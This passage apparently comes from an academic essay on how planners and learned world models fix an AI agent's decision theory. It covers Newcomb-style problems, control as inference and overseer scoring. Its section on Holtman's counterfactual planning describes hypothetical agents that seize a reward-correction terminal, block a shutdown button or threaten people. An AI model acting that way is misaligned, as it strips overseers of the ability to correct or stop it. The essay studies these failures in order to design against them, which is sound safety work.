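The same requirement excludes a plan that many people find attractive. In counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment from Vladimir Nesov, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent knows these rules, and the coin has landed tails.

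Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = 4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth 0. After tails, paying costs $100 and refusing costs nothing. EDT and CDT both recommend refusing at that point, because an agent that has seen tails gives no probability to receiving the $10,000.

A search that starts from the current state has the same problem. The root of its tree already includes the observation of tails, so the coin landed tails in every branch and no branch contains the $10,000. This is true however many simulations the code runs, and whether it conditions or intervenes.

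An updateless agent would pay. It picks the policy that looks best from its original standpoint and follows it even after learning something that makes the policy look bad. A programmer could approximate this by starting the search before the coin toss, comparing whole policies, and then following the best one if the coin lands tails.

Starting the search earlier helps only if the model also takes the agent's policy as an input and predicts different results for different policies. After heads the agent does nothing, so a model that receives only the agent's actions cannot distinguish an agent that would have paid from one that would not. If half of the past players would have paid, such a model predicts $5,000 after heads under either policy. The planner then calculates a value of 2,500 − 50 = 2,450 for paying and 2,500 for refusing, so it refuses.

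XOR blackmail has the same structure. A search that starts after the letter arrives can compare only the results of paying and refusing given the letter. If the search starts before the letter arrives and uses a model that predicts how often each policy leads to a letter, it can find that refusing costs less on average.

### Whether later choices are maximised or predicted

A plan with several steps depends on what the agent will do later. The code can assume that the agent will make the best choice at each later step, or it can use a self-model to predict the choice:

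maximised: V(h) = max_a Q(h, a)

predicted: V(h) = Σ_a ρ(a | h) · Q(h, a)

Here ρ(a | h) is the self-model's probability that the agent will take action a. Meulemans and colleagues analyse both rules. Their ideal planner maximises at every step and does not use the self-model. Their k-step planner maximises over the next k actions and uses the self-model for all later ones. MuZero's standard search is similar, since it favours high-valued actions inside the tree and uses a value network trained on the agent's own games to estimate value beyond it.

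The card game from Douglas and colleagues shows how much this can matter. A diamond start wins only if two more diamonds follow. The model of the game is perfect, but the self-model has learned from random players, so it predicts each later card as a coin toss.

| Number of choices the code maximises over | Value of starting with a diamond | Value of starting with a heart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
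| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 |

The agent starts with a heart when it has one step, has no preference when it has two, and starts with a diamond and wins every game when it has three. The self-model causes the mistake here.

In the forest game, maximising causes the mistake. If past choices were right 90% of the time, a planner that maximises over the later choice uses the inflated value of 0.85 for "visit, then hug", and the agent leaves home. A planner can instead average over a self-model's predictions. Without information about the bear, the self-model predicts hugging half the time and running, which earns 0, the other half. The forest is then worth 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425, the true average for past visits, so the agent stays at home. The network's prediction for hugging is equally confounded in both cases, but averaging cancels the error.

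Meulemans and colleagues expect the two rules to converge if the agent keeps learning. The self-model learns to predict the choices that k-step planning produces. Planning another k steps on top of those predictions then works like planning 2k steps ahead, and so on. They prove that, under additional assumptions, this process approaches full optimal planning for any k. If training has stopped, the self-model no longer updates to match the planner's choices, so the programmer's choice of k still matters.

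### Maximising reward or assuming success

Instead of searching for the action with the highest expected reward, a program can assume that the agent has succeeded and infer what it must have done. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, sets out this method. He adds a variable O to each step, which equals 1 if the step was "optimal", and defines its probability as

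P(O = 1 | s, a) = exp(r(s, a))

where r is the reward. This works as a probability if rewards are never positive, which one can arrange by subtracting the largest possible reward from all of them. The code then conditions on O = 1 at every step and reads off the probability of each action. When the next state s′ is uncertain, this gives an action the value

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[exp(V(s′))]

The exponential gives good outcomes extra weight. Suppose the agent can take a sure reward of 1 or an even gamble on +2 or −2. The expected reward of the gamble is 0, so an ordinary planner takes the sure 1. With exponential weighting, the scores are

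gamble: log(½e² + ½e⁻²) ≈ 1.33

sure reward: log(e¹) = 1

If both options are equally likely beforehand, the inference picks the gamble 58% of the time. The network gave both planners the same even odds.

The gamble scores well because conditioning on success changes the odds of the coin as well as the odds of the action. Given that the agent gambled and succeeded, the probability of +2 is

e² / (e² + e⁻²) ≈ 0.98

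Levine explains that the method in effect assumes the agent can influence its environment's dynamics, with a penalty for departing from the true ones. In this example, the expected reward at the 98% odds is 1.93. Subtracting the penalty of 0.60, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between those odds and even odds, gives the score of 1.33. Levine warns that such optimism can lead to disastrous policies.

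His remedy is to freeze the dynamics, so that inference may change the probabilities of actions but not those of outcomes. The value then becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

The gamble now scores 0 and the sure reward 1. The agent still randomises because the method also rewards varied actions, but it picks the sure reward 73% of the time. A deterministic environment has no probabilities to distort, so the two formulas give the same result.

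Changing one constant in the code can also reverse the ranking. In Levine's framework, the programmer can divide all rewards by a temperature α. With α = 2, the unfrozen formula gives the gamble a score of 2 · log(½e¹ + ½e⁻¹), or about 0.87 on the original scale, which is below the sure reward. As α approaches 0, the score approaches 2, the gamble's best outcome.

For a one-step choice, ranking options by log E[exp(r)] gives the same order as ranking them by expected utility with u = exp(r). We can therefore describe an agent that bets on a coin this way either as a risk-lover who believes the coin is fair or as an optimist who expects to win. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) describes Levine's approach as inference over exponentiated rewards, and reinterprets the K-learning algorithm as a modification of that approach that treats statistical inference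 in a principled way.

Inferring actions from success also treats actions as evidence, because it uses ordinary conditioning. In the copy case, the two universes start with equal weight. The agent gets 3 in the one where both cooperate and 1 in the one where both defect. Conditioning on success multiplies their weights by e³ and e¹, which raises the probability that both cooperate from 50% to 88%, so the agent usually cooperates. This issue does not arise in Levine's own examples, because his agent sees the state and nothing hidden influences its actions.

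### Designers who edit the model

A programmer can also leave the search alone and alter the model it uses. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, by Koen Holtman, proposes doing this for safety. Holtman distinguishes the learning world, where the agent acts and collects records, from the planning world, which designers assemble from the learned predictions. The code finds the best policy in the planning world, and the agent then takes that policy's action in reality. Designers may deliberately make the planning world inaccurate.

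In one example, people can correct an agent's reward function through an input terminal. The current function counts new paperclips. The agent can make 10 paperclips, or it can use its first step to enter a new function at the terminal that pays 10^10000 per step whatever happens. Suppose that the agent would make 10 paperclips in the second step either way, and let γ be the discount factor. If the planning world is accurate, the values over two steps are

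make paperclips: 10 + 10γ

change the function: 0 + γ · 10^10000

so the agent takes over the terminal. Holtman notes that it would fight people for control even if it expected to win only 1% of the time.

To prevent this, designers reroute the arrows in the planning world's causal graph so that the current reward function scores all future steps. Changing the function is then worth only 0 + 10γ, so the agent makes paperclips. The learned predictions stay the same, including the prediction that the terminal would accept the new function. Unlike the do-operator, which cuts only the arrows into the action, Holtman's edits change how later events affect reward.

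Another of his agents has a stop button that, when pressed, makes the agent do nothing from then on. The planning world leaves this mechanism out, so in the planner's calculations the agent continues to act after a press and gains no direct benefit from preventing one. The agent also stops after a fixed time, or if its expected utility in the planning world rises above a limit. The utility limit is meant to detect a sudden increase in the agent's power.

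This design depends on how the code treats later choices. Suppose the agent can earn a reward of 10 in each of five steps, and a person will press the shutdown button after the first step unless the agent spends that step blocking access to it. If the code maximises over later choices as though the button did nothing, leaving the button alone is worth 50 and blocking it is worth 40, so the agent leaves it alone. If the code uses a self-model learned from earlier shutdowns, it predicts that the agent will do nothing after a press. Leaving the button alone is then worth 10 and blocking it is still worth 40, so the agent blocks it. Holtman prevents this by never using a learned self-model in a planning world.

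The edits remove only direct incentives. An agent that wants paperclips might still find that it can threaten people into helping, and that the threats work better if it first blocks the stop button. It might also dismantle the input terminal for scrap metal, because it is indifferent only to the terminal's signal. For this case, Holtman suggests placing the terminal far from the factory and giving the agent an easier source of metal nearby.

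Rerouting an arrow also requires a model that predicts the terminal's signal separately from everything else. MuZero's hidden state has no labelled part for such a signal, and its value network returns one number that reflects how shutdowns affected past returns. Even for Holtman's simplest design, an agent that plans only N steps ahead, the programmer would have to shorten MuZero's search and either discard the value network's estimate or retrain the network to predict rewards only up to step N.

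## The arguments for the planner, the model or neither

Changing either the planner or the world model can change an agent's choice, so the question of which component sets the agent's decision theory is still open. One can argue that the model does, that the planner does, that neither does, or that the answer varies with the decision problem.

### The model supplies the probabilities

The case for the model runs as follows:

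1. EDT and CDT differ only in the supposition function P_a.
2. The trained network supplies P_a.
3. The planner only picks the action with the highest value.
4. Therefore the network determines which theory the agent follows.

The first premise is true of EDT and CDT but not of every decision theory. An updateless agent pays in the counterfactual mugging, even though paying has no higher expected value than refusing under any P_a that is updated on the coin landing tails.

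The second premise fits MuZero, except that its network returns expected utilities instead of probabilities. A value of 0.5 could mean a sure reward of 0.5 or an even chance of 1 or 0, so the same network fits many different P_a. Rezende's forest experiment supports the premise, because the same expectimax search failed with one model and solved the task with the others. It does not test the third premise, because the search never changed.

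The third premise is the weak one. Yu studies robot controllers called world-action models, which predict a future and then infer the action that usually goes with it. Together, these two predictions give the probability of every combination of action and outcome. Suppose a demonstrator took action A 90% of the time and succeeded in 20% of those attempts, and took action B 10% of the time and succeeded in 80% of those. Nothing hidden influenced the choice. Code that samples a future and then a matching action picks A 90% of the time, as the demonstrator did, and succeeds 26% of the time. Code that divides the probability of each action succeeding by the probability of the action gets

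A: 0.18 / 0.90 = 0.2

B: 0.08 / 0.10 = 0.8

and always picks B. The network's output is the same in both cases, and the code determines whether the agent compares actions at all. Code can also change P_a itself, for example by updating a model's weights on the candidate action or by conditioning on success.

In MuZero the third premise is nearly true, because the search compares the network's predictions without changing them, so the network fixes P_a. The conclusion is still too strong, because a P_a that matches the records makes the agent evidential only if the predictions still come true when the agent acts on them.

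### The code sets the action

The case for the planner starts from the way the code calls the network:

1. The world model takes the action as a separate input.
2. The planner's code sets that input to each candidate in turn, whatever the agent would normally do.
3. Setting a variable regardless of its usual causes is an intervention.
4. Therefore every prediction the planner receives is interventional, and the planner makes the agent follow CDT.

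Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026) make most of this argument in *Why We Need World Models for AGI*. They contrast world models with language models, which learn from static text. A world model takes the action as an input, so in their view the action is an intervention on the current state. They write that the match with P(s′ | do(a), s) is "present by construction rather than by emergence". But they add that a world model trained only on passive observations may still learn spurious correlations, and that causal reasoning also requires enough interventional data.

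That qualification defeats the argument. The code sets the network's input, and intervening on the input reveals only what the network computes for that action. Looking up "discharged" in a table of hospital records does not discharge anyone, and the selected row still describes patients whom doctors judged fit to leave. In the game with the prize and the frog, the planner can likewise set the input to "open box 1", but a network trained on the expert's records will still predict the prize with certainty.

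Yu distinguishes two requirements. The controller must clamp the action, which means holding it at the candidate value while predicting the outcome. The action's effect must also be identifiable from the records, which requires exchangeability, consistency and positivity. A planner's code can guarantee clamping but not identifiability.

Alaswad and colleagues also experimented with FLUX, a game whose rules they wrote in ordinary language. Reinforcement learning agents won about 79% of their games, and language models won 11%. But the team had first compiled the rules into a simulator, so the agents' actions were interventions for the same reason as AlphaZero's. The result does not show what a learned transition function would have predicted.

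The argument does succeed when people code the simulator, or when code picks the training actions at random and nothing in the environment predicts the draws. In the second case, though, the code that gathered the data makes the model's predictions interventional, and a planner written later would get them without any causal code of its own.

### Any choice has a causal description

On a third view, the question has no answer:

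1. The planner picks the action with the highest value of some learned function f(a).
2. For any f, there is a causal model in which f(a) is the expected utility of do(a).
3. An agent that maximises the expected utility of do(a) follows CDT.
4. Therefore the agent follows CDT, perhaps with unusual causal beliefs. An evidential description is just as easy to construct, so no fact about the planner or the network settles the matter.

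The second premise is true, because one can always write a model in which the action alone produces the outcomes, with probabilities P_a. Meulemans and colleagues describe how to do this for their embedded agents by replacing the set of universes with a single environment that yields the same predictions. An ordinary agent that is certain of this environment chooses exactly as the embedded agent does. In the copy case, it believes that cooperating makes the other player cooperate, much as Kosoy's learner treats taking one box as the cause of the money.

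Meulemans and colleagues call this construction trivial and object that it hides a difference in belief. Only the embedded agent is uncertain, which matters if the planner uses uncertainty to explore. Thompson sampling, for example, draws a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts as though it were true. In the copy case, the embedded agent draws either the universe where both cooperate or the one where both defect. Within each universe, the other player's move is fixed whatever the agent does, so defecting gives a higher reward and the agent defects. The replacement has only one hypothesis to draw, and cooperates. The two agents therefore choose differently under Thompson sampling, although they made the same choice under the original planner.

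New information can also distinguish two agents that act alike for different reasons. Suppose one agent cooperates because it believes its move causes the other player's move, and another cooperates because it believes both players run the same program. If they learn that the other player sealed its move an hour ago, the first agent starts to defect and the second continues to cooperate. If they learn instead that the other player runs an unrelated program, the second agent defects, while the first has no reason to change.

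The two agents also expect different data if the code sometimes replaces the agent's intended move with a random one and records both, as in the repair for the forest game. The first agent expects the other player to match the executed move, and the second expects the other player to match the intended one.

The third argument therefore fails for an agent whose model can represent these differences. It holds for a frozen network that returns 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting and has no input that distinguishes the cases. Nothing in such an agent makes one description more accurate than the other.

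### Whether deciding is an intervention

A related argument, from Glymour and Meek's *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), doesn't rely on unusual causal beliefs. It holds that much of the debate between the two schools is misplaced. Both can use the same rule, maximising conditional expected utility, but they differ over whether to condition on an event, such as taking one box, or on an intervention that brings the event about. Stern's *Decision and Intervention* (2019) explains that an agent using this rule follows CDT's advice when it represents itself as intervening and EDT's advice when it does not.

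If Glymour and Meek are right, which of the two theories an agent follows depends on a factual belief about where its actions come from. In an AI agent that belief would be part of the world model, so their view favours the model over the planner. But MuZero's network has no variable for whether something outside the usual causes set the action, so it doesn't contain this belief.

The blog post *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions* objects that an agent may be unable to intervene in the required sense, because earlier causes fully determine its choice. It points out that robots face decisions even though almost nobody thinks they are free of such causes. Stern likewise argues that some agents should regard themselves as incapable of intervening and others should be unsure whether they can. He concludes that neither CDT nor EDT gives rational advice in every case.

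Even where interventions are possible, they may not be choices. The post describes a hypothetical agent that sometimes takes one box because of random electromagnetic fluctuations in its muscles. These fluctuations count as interventions because they are independent of the agent's disposition, but the agent has no control over them. Similarly, a move selected by MuZero's exploration noise counts as an intervention on the action, while the move that the search ranks highest does not.

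A further objection, which the post credits to Stern, concerns an agent that is unsure which causal model is true. Suppose it considers two models equally likely. In the first, the agent intervenes to take action a with probability 0.9, and a good outcome also has probability 0.9, independently of the action. In the second, both probabilities are 0.1. The action has no effect on the outcome in either model. But intervening to take a is evidence for the first model, so

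P(good | do(a)) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

while the same calculation for the alternative action gives 0.18. An agent that conditions on its interventions therefore prefers a because of a correlation that is not causal.

The pooled records in Newcomb's problem have this structure, and the chance of a full box was also 0.82. Each earlier agent drew its actions at random from its own policy, so by this standard every action was an intervention, yet the correlation still appeared.

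The post's remedy is Lewis's formula, which keeps the weight of each causal model at 0.5, so the chance of a good outcome is 0.5 for both actions. The post concludes that the concept of an intervention is redundant in decision theory, because the weights already remove the unwanted correlation. By this reasoning, a planner is causal if its code leaves the weights on the hypotheses unchanged when it considers an action. Labelling the action an intervention does not by itself make the planner causal.

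### A causal argument for taking one box

In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) argues that causal decision theorists with accurate beliefs should take one box. If he is right, taking one box doesn't reveal which theory an agent follows, even when its beliefs are true.

Spohn explains his idea with the toxin puzzle. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you sick for a few hours, and a brain scan checks your intention. If you leave the decision until noon, you have no reason to drink, because the scan is over. Spohn argues that the scientist asked for a decision before midnight, and that this decision causes both the payment and the drinking. The $10,000 outweighs a few hours of sickness.

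Spohn treats Newcomb's problem in the same way. The usual causal graph contains the action and the prediction but leaves out the decision, the agent's state of belief and desire that ends in an intention. Spohn adds the decision and lets it cause both the action and the prediction. Deciding on one box then causes the predictor to fill it. Taking the decision out of the graph leaves what he calls a shadow arrow from the action to the prediction. The arrow stands for their common cause, the decision, although it looks like backward causation. With the arrow in place, the usual calculation favours taking one box.

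Spohn does not treat every correlation this way. If a gene causes both lung cancer and the desire to smoke, he advises smoking, as CDT normally does. If the desire itself caused cancer by a separate route, he would advise against having the desire at all. An agent of Spohn's kind would therefore pet the kitten, while an EDT agent without a telltale feeling to go by would not. Both would take one box, so Newcomb's problem alone does not distinguish them.

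A network trained on actions and predictions does not learn whether Spohn's graph applies. In a graph that Spohn attributes to Eells, an earlier factor influences both the prediction and the decision, but the decision does not influence the prediction. Spohn agrees that taking both boxes is rational there. The two graphs can produce identical records, so the network returns the same numbers for both, and a planner that maximises those numbers takes one box either way.

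Spohn acknowledges that his account may be weak in requiring the agent to have been committed to one box before it ever thought about the problem. Software meets this condition more easily than people do, because its code and weights exist before the forecast and a predictor can run them. But the agent did not choose its weights, so it is debatable whether they amount to a decision.

### Agents with an overseer

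The last argument uses Oesterheld's result on agents that maximise a score from an overseer:

1. The agent and the overseer each have a way of supposing that an action occurs.
2. If the overseer sees the result, the agent's theory determines the behaviour. If the overseer sees only the action, the overseer's theory does.
3. A planner and its world model are related in the same way as the agent and the overseer.
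4. Therefore the planner's theory prevails in some problems and the model's in others.

Oesterheld proves the second premise. Let U be the utility of what happens and R the overseer's score. If the overseer sees enough of the result that knowing the action would give it no further information about U, the score is its best estimate of U. By the law of total expectation, an agent's expectation of the score then equals the agent's expectation of U. An evidential agent therefore maximises E[U | a], and a causal agent maximises E[U | do(a)].

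If the overseer sees only the action, the score depends on nothing else that is linked to the action. Conditioning on the action and intervening on it then give the same expected score:

E[R | a] = E[R | do(a)]

Both kinds of agent pick whichever action the overseer's formula favours. In Newcomb's problem with a 90% accurate predictor, the results are as follows.

| What the overseer does | Evidential agent | Causal agent |
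|---|---|---|
| Sees the money | one box | both boxes |
| Sees only the action, and conditions on it | one box | one box |
| Sees only the action, and intervenes on it | both boxes | both boxes |

The argument fails at its third premise. A world model returns its prediction before anything happens, so it resembles an overseer who sees only the action. If the analogy were exact, the model would set the agent's decision theory in every problem, and the conclusion would not follow. Oesterheld's agent also has its own model of the world, so it corresponds to the planner and the world model together, and his overseer to whatever supplies the rewards.

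The result is still useful for agents that learn from an overseer's scores. Suppose MuZero trains on scores from an overseer who sees only the action. A hidden factor cannot confound these scores, because each depends on the action alone. The network learns the score for every action the agent has tried often enough, and the planner picks the action with the highest score. The overseer's decision theory then determines the choice, whether the planner conditions or intervenes. If the overseer sees the money, the rewards reflect it, and hidden factors and predictors can again affect what the network learns.

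Oesterheld recommends that designers who want to leave these judgements to the overseer have it assign rewards before it observes anything new about the world. This makes the rewards less accurate, which may slow learning. If the overseer sees both the action and part of the result, designers have to align both the overseer's decision theory and the agent's. His proofs cover single decisions and leave out learning.

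A causal overseer who sees only the action also faces a dilemma. Once the agent has taken one box, the overseer agrees that $900,000 is the best estimate of what the agent earned. But if the overseer gives that score, the agent will take one box, which the overseer thinks is a mistake. To get the agent to take both boxes, the overseer has to score with a formula they consider less accurate. World-model training with the usual loss doesn't allow this, because that loss penalises any departure from the recorded outcomes. So if a correlation holds for the agent's own choices, a developer who wants causal behaviour has to change the data, the loss or the code.

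### Swapping the parts

None of the four arguments holds for every design. A more direct test of what a component contributes is to replace it and see whether the agent's choice changes.

In the copy case, the world model can treat the two players' moves as linked, which gives two possible universes, or as independent, which gives four. The planner can condition on the candidate action or intervene on it. The table gives the value of cooperating, then of defecting.

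| World model | Planner conditions | Planner intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| Moves linked | 3 and 1: cooperates | 1.5 and 3: defects |
| Moves independent | 1.5 and 3: defects | 1.5 and 3: defects |

An agent cooperates only if it has both the linked model and the conditioning planner. Replacing either part makes it defect, so both are responsible for its cooperation. An agent with the linked model and an intervening planner will cooperate only if its planner is replaced, and one with the independent model and a conditioning planner only if its model is replaced. An agent with the independent model and an intervening planner needs both replaced. The question of which component determines the choice can therefore be answered only for a particular agent and a particular replacement.

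Meulemans and colleagues measure how closely a model links the agent to its environment. For a universe λ that combines policy π with environment ν, and prior weights w, the measure is

S = log [w(λ) / (w(π) · w(ν))]

In the linked model, each universe has weight ½, and so does each player's move taken alone. S is therefore log₂ 2, or 1 bit, compared with 0 in the independent model. They warn that weights can be strongly linked without changing any prediction, so a high S doesn't guarantee a different choice.

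A weak link between the two moves may not be enough for cooperation either. Suppose each move is equally likely to be cooperation or defection, and the two moves match with probability m. An intervening planner defects whatever m is. A conditioning planner values cooperating at 3m and defecting at 5 − 4m, so it cooperates only when m is above 5/7, or about 71%.

The table applies to models that keep their universes and weights separate. MuZero's network does not, so a developer would have to retrain it to make a cooperating MuZero agent defect without changing the rewards or the rule for maximising them. In this design the world model determines P_a, but only because people wrote a planner that uses the network's predictions unchanged.

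The swaps also assume that learning has stopped. Meulemans and colleagues point out that an embedded agent's planning procedure and prior weights both shape its policy, which is part of the universe it is learning about. Suppose both copies have the linked model but use intervening planners for one round. Both defect, and each agent's model then rules out the universe where both cooperate. Restoring the conditioning planners doesn't restore cooperation, because the model now gives cooperating a probability of zero and has no conditional prediction for it.

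### What a developer can specify

A developer who wants causal choices can write code that intervenes, provided the model keeps its hypotheses and their weights separate. With a single network, the developer has to get interventional predictions through the data, either by randomising actions so that nothing in the environment predicts them or by recording the information that earlier policies acted on.

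Evidential choices require both code that conditions on the action and a model whose correlation holds for the new agent. For the correlation to hold, the developer can train the model on games played by the agent itself, or by agents that the predictor or the copy will treat in the same way.

Some correlation may also come from the prior. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a universal prior favouring simple universes always links the agent's policy to its environment to some degree. Universes that contain similar agents take less information to describe, so the prior gives them more weight. A developer who combined such a prior with a conditioning planner would get some linkage without intending it. Their ideal prior is incomputable, so the theorem does not show how strong the effect would be in a trained network.

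A developer can test a finished agent with two versions of the prisoner's dilemma in which the opponent has already committed to its move. In one version the opponent is a copy of the agent, and in the other it is an unrelated program whose moves are independent of the agent's. A causal agent defects in both versions. An evidential agent cooperates with the copy and defects against the unrelated program. An agent that has only learned that opponents usually cooperate when it does will cooperate in both. The test works only if the agent can observe which opponent it faces and its training covered both kinds.
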